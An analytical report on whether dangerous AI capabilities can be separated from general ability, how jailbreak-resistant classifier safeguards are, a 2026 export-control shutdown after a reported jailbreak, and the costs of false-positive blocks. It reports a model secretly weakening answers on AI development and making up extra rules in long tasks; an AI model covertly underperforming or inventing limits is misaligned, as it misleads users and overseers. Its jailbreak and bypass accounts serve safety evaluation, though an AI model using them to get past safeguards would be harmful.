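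Ding and Anderson describe the new Chinese models as weaker at attack and better at defence. If they are right, attack and defence can be separated further than any experiment in the table has shown. But their article cites no independent measurement of the change and doesn't explain how Tencent or Moonshot achieved it. The method matters because anyone with the weights can easily undo training that only teaches a model to refuse. An outside tester would want to compare each model's attack and defence scores before and after the change, then fine-tune the model on exploit code and test it again. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

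### How closely dangerous ability follows general ability

The main argument against separation is that models which are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Researchers can express this with a general factor, a single number for each model that predicts its scores on many different tests. In its simplest form:

score of model i on test j = a(j) × g(i) + e(i, j)

Here g(i) is the general ability of model i, a(j) is how strongly test j depends on that ability, and e(i, j) is the part of the score that general ability doesn't explain. If e is small for tests of hacking or virology, a developer can predict a model's dangerous abilities from its general ability. Jakub Pachocki's proposal to limit models by perplexity relies on such a relationship.

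A strong correlation would still not show that the abilities are inseparable. Most models learn from roughly the same mixture of text, so a larger model gets better at both virology and poetry. Testing whether the two abilities can be separated requires changing that mixture. The filtering experiments did this and produced models with a very large e. Rathi and Radford's best model had nearly normal general ability but the medical knowledge of a vastly weaker model.

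Still, a model usually picks up some of a removed ability from the remaining data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from scraps of French inside English documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that a model could also help with a dangerous synthesis by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques, neither of which is a problem by itself. A filter for dangerous documents would therefore not remove material on either subject.

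The protein experiments give a rough measure of this leakage. One test measured how well models predict the effects of mutations on what a protein does. As unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their predictions for viral proteins improved, and models trained without any viral proteins achieved 36% of that improvement. The margin of error is wide (13% to 60%), but at least some skill with viruses evidently comes from training on other proteins.

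The average also hides large differences between viruses. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering lowered the largest model's mutation scores. For the family that includes influenza, filtering made almost no difference. Scores tended to fall most where the unfiltered model had scored highest, so the model may have had little skill with influenza to remove. A developer who tested only the average could think filtering had reduced the model's skill with a particular pathogen when it had barely changed.

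Anthropic's virus-shell task suggests that a dangerous capability can be entangled with the rest of a frontier model, because Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at the task without explicit training for it. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Dyno Therapeutics supplied the candidate designs and that Anthropic called such tasks "simple but important".

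The result has two possible explanations. The skill may come from general scientific reasoning, in which case filtering out particular documents wouldn't remove it. Or the model may have learned it from virology and gene therapy papers in its training data, which a filter could remove. Anthropic compared a general model with specialised ones, which can't show which explanation is right. To find out, it would have to train a copy of the general model without those papers and repeat the task. The result also comes from Anthropic itself and concerns one narrow prediction about a virus that gene therapists use.

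Hacking is probably harder to separate than biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small share of documents, and fails on broad tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking requires some precise knowledge, but it also depends heavily on the ability to read and write code, which developers want to keep. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defensive security. Bengio and colleagues also report that improvements increasingly come from methods applied after pretraining. If a model becomes good at finding flaws through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, filtering its pretraining data won't prevent it.

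### Recognising a dangerous request

A developer can restrict a dangerous capability at the point of use without removing it from the model, but a classifier then has to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. The best measurements of how well classifiers make such distinctions come from classifiers that sort training documents. These measurements are only a partial guide, because a request is usually shorter than a document and its author may be trying to disguise it.

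The clearest results are in biology. Rathi and Radford's small document classifier scored 0.94 out of 1 at separating medical from non-medical text, on a measure that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. Recognising dangerous material within a subject is much harder. Shilov and colleagues note that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

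Anthropic's researchers had a similar problem. Their most accurate classifier scored 0.96 on test documents written by a language model. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model was slightly better at weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

A classifier can probably tell a question about a patient's blood pressure from one about how a virus enters a cell. It will have more trouble telling apart two questions about the same virus, one from a hospital doctor and the other from someone who wants to make the virus spread more easily. Anthropic's choice to block most biology and chemistry in Fable 5 is consistent with this difficulty. Such restrictions affect ordinary research often enough that IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* advises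 scientists to record when a weaker model has answered in place of Fable 5.1.

In computer security, how clearly harmless help can be separated from dangerous help depends on how far the user has got. A programmer might ask why a program crashes when a file name is too long, and the answer may be that the program writes past the end of its memory. An attacker would want to know the same thing, so at this stage debugging and attacking are the same task. They diverge when somebody asks for code that uses the crash to take over another machine, though even that person may be a tester who needs to prove that the flaw is serious. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic moved its public limit to roughly this point, allowing the search for flaws and blocking exploits. This is evidence of where one developer thinks the line lies. To show that the line is sharp, Anthropic would have to publish how often its classifier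 misclassifies real requests.

AI research has the least clear boundary of the three. The code that trains a spam filter looks much like the code that trains a frontier model, and the danger comes from thousands of ordinary improvements adding up, so no single answer needs to look alarming. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI, which shows that a developer can try to separate this capability but not that it can do so accurately. Removing the subject from the training data would also remove a lot of programming knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out only papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work. That might make a model less inclined to misbehave, but it would do little to stop it from speeding up AI research.

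On present evidence, dangerous capabilities are easiest to separate in biology, both inside the model and at the point of use, as long as the restriction covers a whole subject such as virology. For hacking, a developer can recognise working exploits at the point of use, but *Open Technical Problems* still treats separation inside the model as unresolved. For AI research, none of these studies has demonstrated separation in either place. Separability is a matter of degree, and a developer that relies on it should have to demonstrate it for the domain in question, with figures for how much of the dangerous ability remains, how much harmless ability is lost, and how much work it takes to restore what was removed.

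## Whether a limit on one capability holds under attack

Nobody has yet shown how to separate hacking from programming inside a frontier model, so a developer that restricts hacking usually releases a model that can still do it and relies on safeguards to block it. The restriction is only as effective as those safeguards. Anyone who gets past all the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 has a model as capable at hacking as Claude Mythos 5.

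Much of the dispute about scope is about whether safeguards can withstand jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. People can't jailbreak a model they can't access, so someone who expects every safeguard to fail has a strong reason to prefer limiting the whole model to approved users. There is little reason to exclude ordinary users such as accountants if, like others in the dispute, one expects the safeguards to mostly hold.

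No developer claims that its safeguards are perfect. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), concedes that the company probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, which it defines as prompts or programs that let a user work with a model as if its safeguards weren't there. Anthropic aims to make these jailbreaks so slow and costly to find that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

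### Layers and the safety margin

A harmful request to one of the newer models has to get past trained refusals, classifiers and account checks. If it does, the developer may still catch it in a later review of its records, close the account and fix the weakness. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also used classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it runs.

Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their failures were unrelated. Some failures probably are related, because refusals and classifiers both depend on how a neural network processes the same words, so a disguised request that gets past one may also get past the other. Account checks and later review use other evidence, such as who is asking and how often.

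Computer security is the hardest area for the classifiers because most of its skills are dual use, meaning that attackers and defenders both need them. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four classes that Fable 5's cyber classifiers were meant to sort requests into.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
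| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised test break-ins, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying logs | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

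The boundary between the two middle classes, high risk and low risk, depends on what other companies' models can do. If a rival releases a model that is better at finding flaws, some requests move from high risk to low risk even though Fable 5 hasn't changed.

Anthropic deliberately blocks part of the low-risk and benign classes, and calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and requests become dangerous at 80. If a developer blocks only requests that score 80 or more, a phrasing that lowers the score by a few points can let dangerous requests through. If the developer blocks from 50 instead, the phrasing has to lower the score by more than 30 points, the width of the margin, before any dangerous request gets through.

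The comparison with a single line is inaccurate because real jailbreaks don't lower every score by the same amount. A narrow jailbreak might have no effect on most requests but still unlock one dangerous task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the margin or slightly beyond it, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any of its earlier models, which meant blocking some users' harmless requests.

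### What testers have found

Anthropic's headline result for Fable 5 is that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. SC Media adds detail from the model's system card. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single, simpler task. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of its single-message requests for help with attacks, but other partners found a handful of jailbreaks.

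The UK's AISI got further, though Anthropic says in its launch post only that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's own model card, that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to longer tasks with tools within days. The two accounts are compatible if the jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. The second is more worrying, though, because serious hacking takes many steps.

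Hours of testing are a poor measure unless the testers' skill is known, because skill at breaking models varies widely. A developer would probably learn more from a few days of AISI's testing than from 1,000 hours of a public bounty. In a public contest that the testing company Gray Swan ran in November 2026, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Those who succeeded did so about 133 times each on average.

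Good results can also go out of date quickly. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences withstood 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February AISI developed a stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

OpenAI's main published figure for GPT-6 Astra measures trained refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's training therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI presents the figure as a measure of the model's own behaviour, with classifiers and account monitoring as further layers, so it is weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed against the whole system. It also cannot be compared with Anthropic's bounty results, because the two companies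 counted different things.

The best comparison under equal conditions comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tested four models in July. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, a looser test than Anthropic's. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an estimated $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,200.

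So safeguards on a few subjects can hold up much better than most critics of narrow restrictions assume, at least against known techniques. But FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the result does not certify security. FAR.AI withheld some attacks, and its cost figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* bears out the warning, reporting that somebody found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

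Gray Swan publishes the most recent independent figures, and they cover chemistry and biology. Its *Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For biological weapons this was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and for chemical weapons 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%. These rates look small until one allows for repetition. If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts at biology succeeds would be:

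1 − (1 − 0.029)^50 ≈ 0.77

Attempts aren't independent, because someone whose first 20 fail may be bad at breaking safeguards. A single break is also far from enough to produce a weapon. Still, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's finding that safeguards in these two fields weaken under sustained pressure. The calculation shows why account checks matter so much. A developer that notices the first ten failures can close the account before the fiftieth attempt.

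Outside testing before release has meanwhile become less consistent. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI had no access to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 before they came out in September. It can still test them now, but customers are already using the models with any flaws it might find. AISI had got further with Fable 5 than any other tester, so its absence is a real loss of evidence.

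### The June 2026 directive

Three days after Fable 5's public release, its cyber safeguards became a concern for the US government. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, had found a way past them. According to Anthropic, the researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. CNAS also mentions researchers at several other companies.

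On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to "the Mythos or Fable models". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the order. It applied to foreigners anywhere, including those in the United States and among Anthropic's employees, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

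The government said little publicly about its reasons for the restrictions. According to Bloomberg, the letter cited export law but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second applies when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), this risk was Lutnick's actual concern.

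The administration described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS, which also writes that the order came after Anthropic failed to fix the problem immediately and take the model down. Officials had been nervous for months. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, as saying that Amodei came to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks thought there was "some truth to it". The unauthorised access that Ferren mentions was reportedly also a worry, though it was unrelated to Fable 5's classifiers.

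Anthropic called the response disproportionate to "a narrow potential jailbreak" and argued that the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. It then tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

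If these tests are right, the bypass got through part of the safety margin but reached none of the capabilities that set Fable 5 apart. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models it used, and the security specialists who protested against the order had reached the same view. The comparison shows that other models could produce what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but not what a determined attacker could get out of it by the same route. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but an official who had only just heard of the report could reasonably have wanted that claim tested before accepting it. That would have justified a few days of urgent testing, perhaps with the cyber functions switched off. It is harder to see how it justified closing the model to everyone for more than two weeks.

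The government relaxed its order in stages. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. For four days, some American organisations could use Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber block, while nobody could use Fable 5, which has it, even for harmless tasks such as summarising a contract. Restoring the less restricted model first makes sense if the government trusted a list of approved users more than it trusted a classifier.

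Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often in routine coding. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. Diversion means that a product ends up with a forbidden user. The word "now" suggests that he withdrew the controls because of the new safeguards, though he didn't say so.

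### Why a small failure closed a whole model

A minor failure of a narrow restriction had led to a restriction on the whole model, and the legal tool helps explain why. An export licence controls who may receive an item, and the item here was the model, so the order could not block hacking while allowing other uses. The order was also a poor match for the problem, because a ban on foreigners doesn't fix a jailbreak that works just as well for an American criminal as for a Russian intelligence officer.

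CNAS calls the order the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had long held, in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely without receiving a copy is not an export. A bill to let the department control such remote use was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) called the order a significant new application of export law that raised questions for AI developers generally.

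A whole-model restriction also applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no reported failure. On the day the government readmitted Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would limit Sol to customers the administration had approved, about 20 according to AsiaOne. The company said that Sol did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold and that it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default.

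A developer that relies on a narrow restriction therefore faces two dangers if the barrier leaks: the harm from the leak itself, and the chance that a government will respond by closing all access. Because even a harmless leak could prompt a shutdown, the developer has a reason to set a much wider safety margin than preventing harm would require. Anthropic's new classifier, which raises more false alarms, was a step in that direction. The episode also gives some support to limiting access to approved users from the start, but the evidence is weak because the failure in June was mostly in the means of judging how serious a leak was.

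### Grading a jailbreak

Nobody in June had an agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a disastrous one. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores four things:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
2. Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
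3. Ease of use: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum gives a level from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if the developer has no quick repair, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, no matter how broad or easy it is.

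According to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could do everything that the bypass had unlocked, so Amazon's finding scores zero for capability gain and is rated level 0. If the technique had instead turned up flaws that no other model could find, capability gain would be high. Breadth would be above zero, because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities and only a technique limited to one scores zero. Discoverability would be low as long as the researchers kept the method private. The total would depend on how much skilled prompting the technique needed, and could well have justified urgent action. The rating therefore depends heavily on the capability gain score. Anthropic wrote the scale after the event, and the scale yields the rating that Anthropic had already argued for, which is a reason to have someone else do the scoring.

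Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak scores zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

That makes sense for one old flaw, but with a moving baseline, one company's poor safeguards can make failures at every other company look less serious. FAR.AI estimated that a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24 to find, so assessors could count what a jailbroken Grok can do as already available. The reasoning is sound for any single jailbreak, since the attacker could have used another model. But if every developer applied it, standards could fall across the industry.

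CNAS proposes a different set of four measures, three of which roughly match Anthropic's. The other is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak survives only a single exchange or lasts through a long task that the model does by itself. This distinction made AISI's result on Fable 5 important. CNAS also wants the government to run the assessments and match its response to the result. Its options range from repairing the one weakness, through a wider overhaul of the safeguards and identity checks for users, to closing public access. If officials had used such a list in June, Anthropic's version of the facts would have supported the mildest response. The government's version might have supported a stronger one, but the government would have had to explain why.

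The Frontier Model Forum has since turned the idea into an industry proposal, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes version 1.0, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. The framework scores the same four things from 0 to 3 and groups them into severity and likelihood. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it leaves the model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards, and the top score for breadth if the technique works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of attack. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

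## What a restriction costs when it is too wide or too narrow

A wide safety margin makes a classifier harder to get around, but it also leads the classifier to flag more harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and reported that they had sent work to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

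The 5% figure is hard to interpret because it counts a long session with one blocked question the same as a session in which every question was blocked. It also combines correct and mistaken blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions that the classifiers wrongly interrupted. The figure comes from Anthropic's own early traffic, which outsiders can't inspect.

### Who ran into the blocks

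The blocks affected some users far more often than others. CovertSwarm, a firm that tests companies' security, complains in *Claude Fable 5* that for security testers "that 5% is the job".

Independent testers found the same concentration, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a set of ten tests, recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took over halfway through. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

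The effect of a block on Fable 5 users depended on whether another model answered instead. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 did. API customers got only a refusal unless they had switched on this fallback. Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the fallback on, it got 93% right and came second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, it scored 56% and came 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%. A chemistry teacher who forgot to enable the fallback would therefore have noticed much sooner than a firm that used Fable 5 for office work, which might not have noticed at all.

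*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked", which caught everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic refined the classifier.

Anthropic also gives examples of why the line is hard to draw. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions can describe a dangerous task in the same terms.

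### How Anthropic narrowed them

The first change after launch widened the blocks. Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the model returned from its June suspension with a new classifier that might produce more false positives. After that, Anthropic loosened the blocks three times.

| Date (2026) | Change | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
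| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cyber classifier | More false positives, no figure |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

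For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules for what to block and what to allow, and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, wrote new training data based on the rules, and retrained the classifier. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic said the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

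In September, Anthropic opened vulnerability searches to the public but kept blocking exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), and scans for flaws in compiled programs when the user has no source code.

Taken at face value, two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cyber blocks, and successive cuts of 85% and 40% would leave 9% of the biology blocks. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured different products at different times and the July classifier had changed the starting point for cybersecurity.

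A classifier may block less because it makes fewer mistakes or because the developer has decided to allow more, and in September both happened. Anthropic describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, but adds that this is partly because users may now search for vulnerabilities. In July, Anthropic had classed some of that work as high-risk and meant to block it, so those blocks ended because the policy changed, not because the classifier improved. Without separate figures for the two effects, outsiders can't tell how much more accurate the classifier became.

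### Harmful requests that get through

To judge whether a narrower block is better, one needs to know the classifier's miss rate, the share of harmful requests it lets through, as well as its false positives. A developer could eliminate false positives by switching the classifier off, but it would then block no harmful requests either.

Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's single-message requests for help with attacks, with or without known jailbreak techniques, so the miss rate on that test set was zero. It also reported that the classifiers had stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tests, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. Both results concern cybersecurity and came before Anthropic loosened the blocks. Its August and September announcements give no miss rate for the revised classifiers. In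 August, it said it had verified that the new biology classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. For Fable 5.1, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations, used automated attacks from Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic described the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as equally robust.

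The evidence for Fable 5.1 mostly concerns the worst failures. A classifier with no critical jailbreak can still let through 5% of undisguised harmful requests. "Generally" blocking harmful requests could mean blocking 99% of them or 90%, and ten times as many would get through at 90%.

Anthropic can't count the harmful requests its classifiers miss in live traffic, because it doesn't know about them. But it could run the old and new classifiers on the same set of requests that experts have labelled harmful, and publish both results alongside the fall in false positives. It may have already run this comparison, since it must have verified the August classifier somehow.

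Without such figures, the public evidence will tend to favour narrowing restrictions. Customers who run into false positives complain or leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). But victims of an attack rarely complain to the developer whose model helped with it, because they usually have no way of knowing which model it was.

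### The hidden limit on AI development

In June, Anthropic apologised for a secret limit on AI-development work in Claude Fable 5. The model weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) traces the limit to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it had very few false positives because users couldn't see it.

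Critics protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction's scope, since Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed barring the leading laboratory from using its top model for such work and letting everyone else use it.

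Within two days, Anthropic announced it would make the limit visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as already happened in cybersecurity and biology, and API customers would receive a reason. Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced the company's explanation on his blog, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

Anthropic said that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly". An attacker who sees a notice knows that the attempt failed and can rephrase the request until the notice no longer appears, so the developer has to block a wide range of similar requests and test the boundary thoroughly. Without a notice, the attacker doesn't know which attempts failed, and the developer can set the boundary much closer to the requests it is worried about. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned that users might see more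 false positives.

So Anthropic had given up openness to get a narrower scope, and then reversed that decision. The reasoning is sound, but probably only for a while, because a competitor could ask Fable 5 and another model the same questions and compare the answers. Anthropic had also told competitors what to look for by describing the limit in the system card.

The 0.03% estimate excludes people who weren't affected but had to wonder whether they were. More than five months later, users were still accusing Claude of obstructing long machine-learning projects, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic product manager, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some complaints to excessive caution, in which the model makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following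 them after they stop being useful. He may well be right, but a company that has secretly weakened answers before will have trouble convincing people that a bad answer is an ordinary fault.

Anthropic has since limited this ability in another way. Help Net Security reports that, while training Fable 5.2, the company held back gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Anthropic says that these skills are about as good as in Claude Opus 5.5 and that general programming ability didn't suffer. If so, there is no classifier to wrongly flag requests on this subject, and no notice for users to probe. But Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model and therefore the same limit, so vetted users can't get the full ability either. Anthropic's claim about programming needs an independent test, because AI research is the hardest of these fields to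 separate from ordinary programming.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can compare blocked harmless requests with missed harmful ones on the same scale. The numbers are invented, although the 5% matches Anthropic's upper limit for Fable 5.

Suppose a model has 10 million sessions, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones would block 99 harmful sessions and about 500,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked session in 5,000 would be harmful. When harmful use is this rare, even a very accurate classifier will mostly block innocent people.

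That sounds like a bad bargain, but the alternative might be to withhold the model, which stops all 10 million sessions. To compare the two, let:

- q be the share of sessions that are harmful
- f be the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions blocked
- m be the miss rate
- u be the share of the harm that the attacker could not have caused with other tools
- H be the average harm from a harmful session that gets through
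- b be the average benefit of a harmless session.

Withholding the model brings no benefit and no added harm. Releasing it with the narrow gate is therefore better when the benefit of the harmless sessions that get through exceeds the added harm from the harmful ones:

(1 − q)(1 − f)b > q · m · u · H

If each harmless session is worth $1, the 9.5 million that get through are worth about $9.5 million. One harmful session also gets through. If u is 0.5, the attacker could have done half the damage anyway, so the release adds half of H. The benefit equals the added harm when H is about $19 million. If H is lower, the narrow gate is better, and if H is higher, the developer should withhold the model.

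The result depends heavily on the miss rate, m. If every attacker learns of a universal jailbreak, m rises to 1, all 100 harmful sessions get through, and the break-even harm falls to about $190,000. Even if the developer thinks there is only a 5% chance of such a jailbreak, the average miss rate is about 6% and the break-even harm is about $3.2 million, a sixth of the original figure.

A developer who fears greater harm can also widen the block. Suppose a stricter classifier wrongly blocks 10% of harmless sessions and misses 0.5% of harmful ones. With the other numbers unchanged, the options compare as follows.

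| Option | Harmless sessions lost | Harmful sessions missed | Best when the average harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 100 | Below about $10,000 |
| Narrow gate | 500,000 | 1 | $10,000 to $2 million |
| Wider gate | 1 million | 0.5 on average | $2 million to $36 million |
| Withhold the model | Nearly 10 million | 0 | Above $36 million |

In this example, a developer who expects a harm of $25 million should widen the block and release the model, although the narrow gate alone would fail the comparison. Widening the block helps only if the extra blocks catch more harmful requests, which is another reason to publish miss rates.

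### What the calculation leaves out

The $1 benefit is too high if blocked users get a useful answer from an older model. They could also use that model if the developer withheld the new one, so b should measure only how much better the new model is. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled by itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. If the value of a session were proportional to these pass rates, the older model would provide about 70% of it. The benefit would then be about 30 cents, and the break-even harm for the narrow gate would fall from $19 million to slightly under $6 million. A good fallback therefore reduces the cost of withholding the model as well as the cost of a wide block.

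Averaging also gives every blocked session the same value. Half a million blocked sessions could cost far more than $500,000, because the classifiers block security specialists and biologists much more often than other people, and one of their blocked sessions might have led to a fix for a flaw in software that millions of people use.

The formula does not account for stolen weights. This has little effect on the comparison between the two gates, since the developer has to guard the same weights in both cases, but it matters to someone deciding whether to train the model at all.

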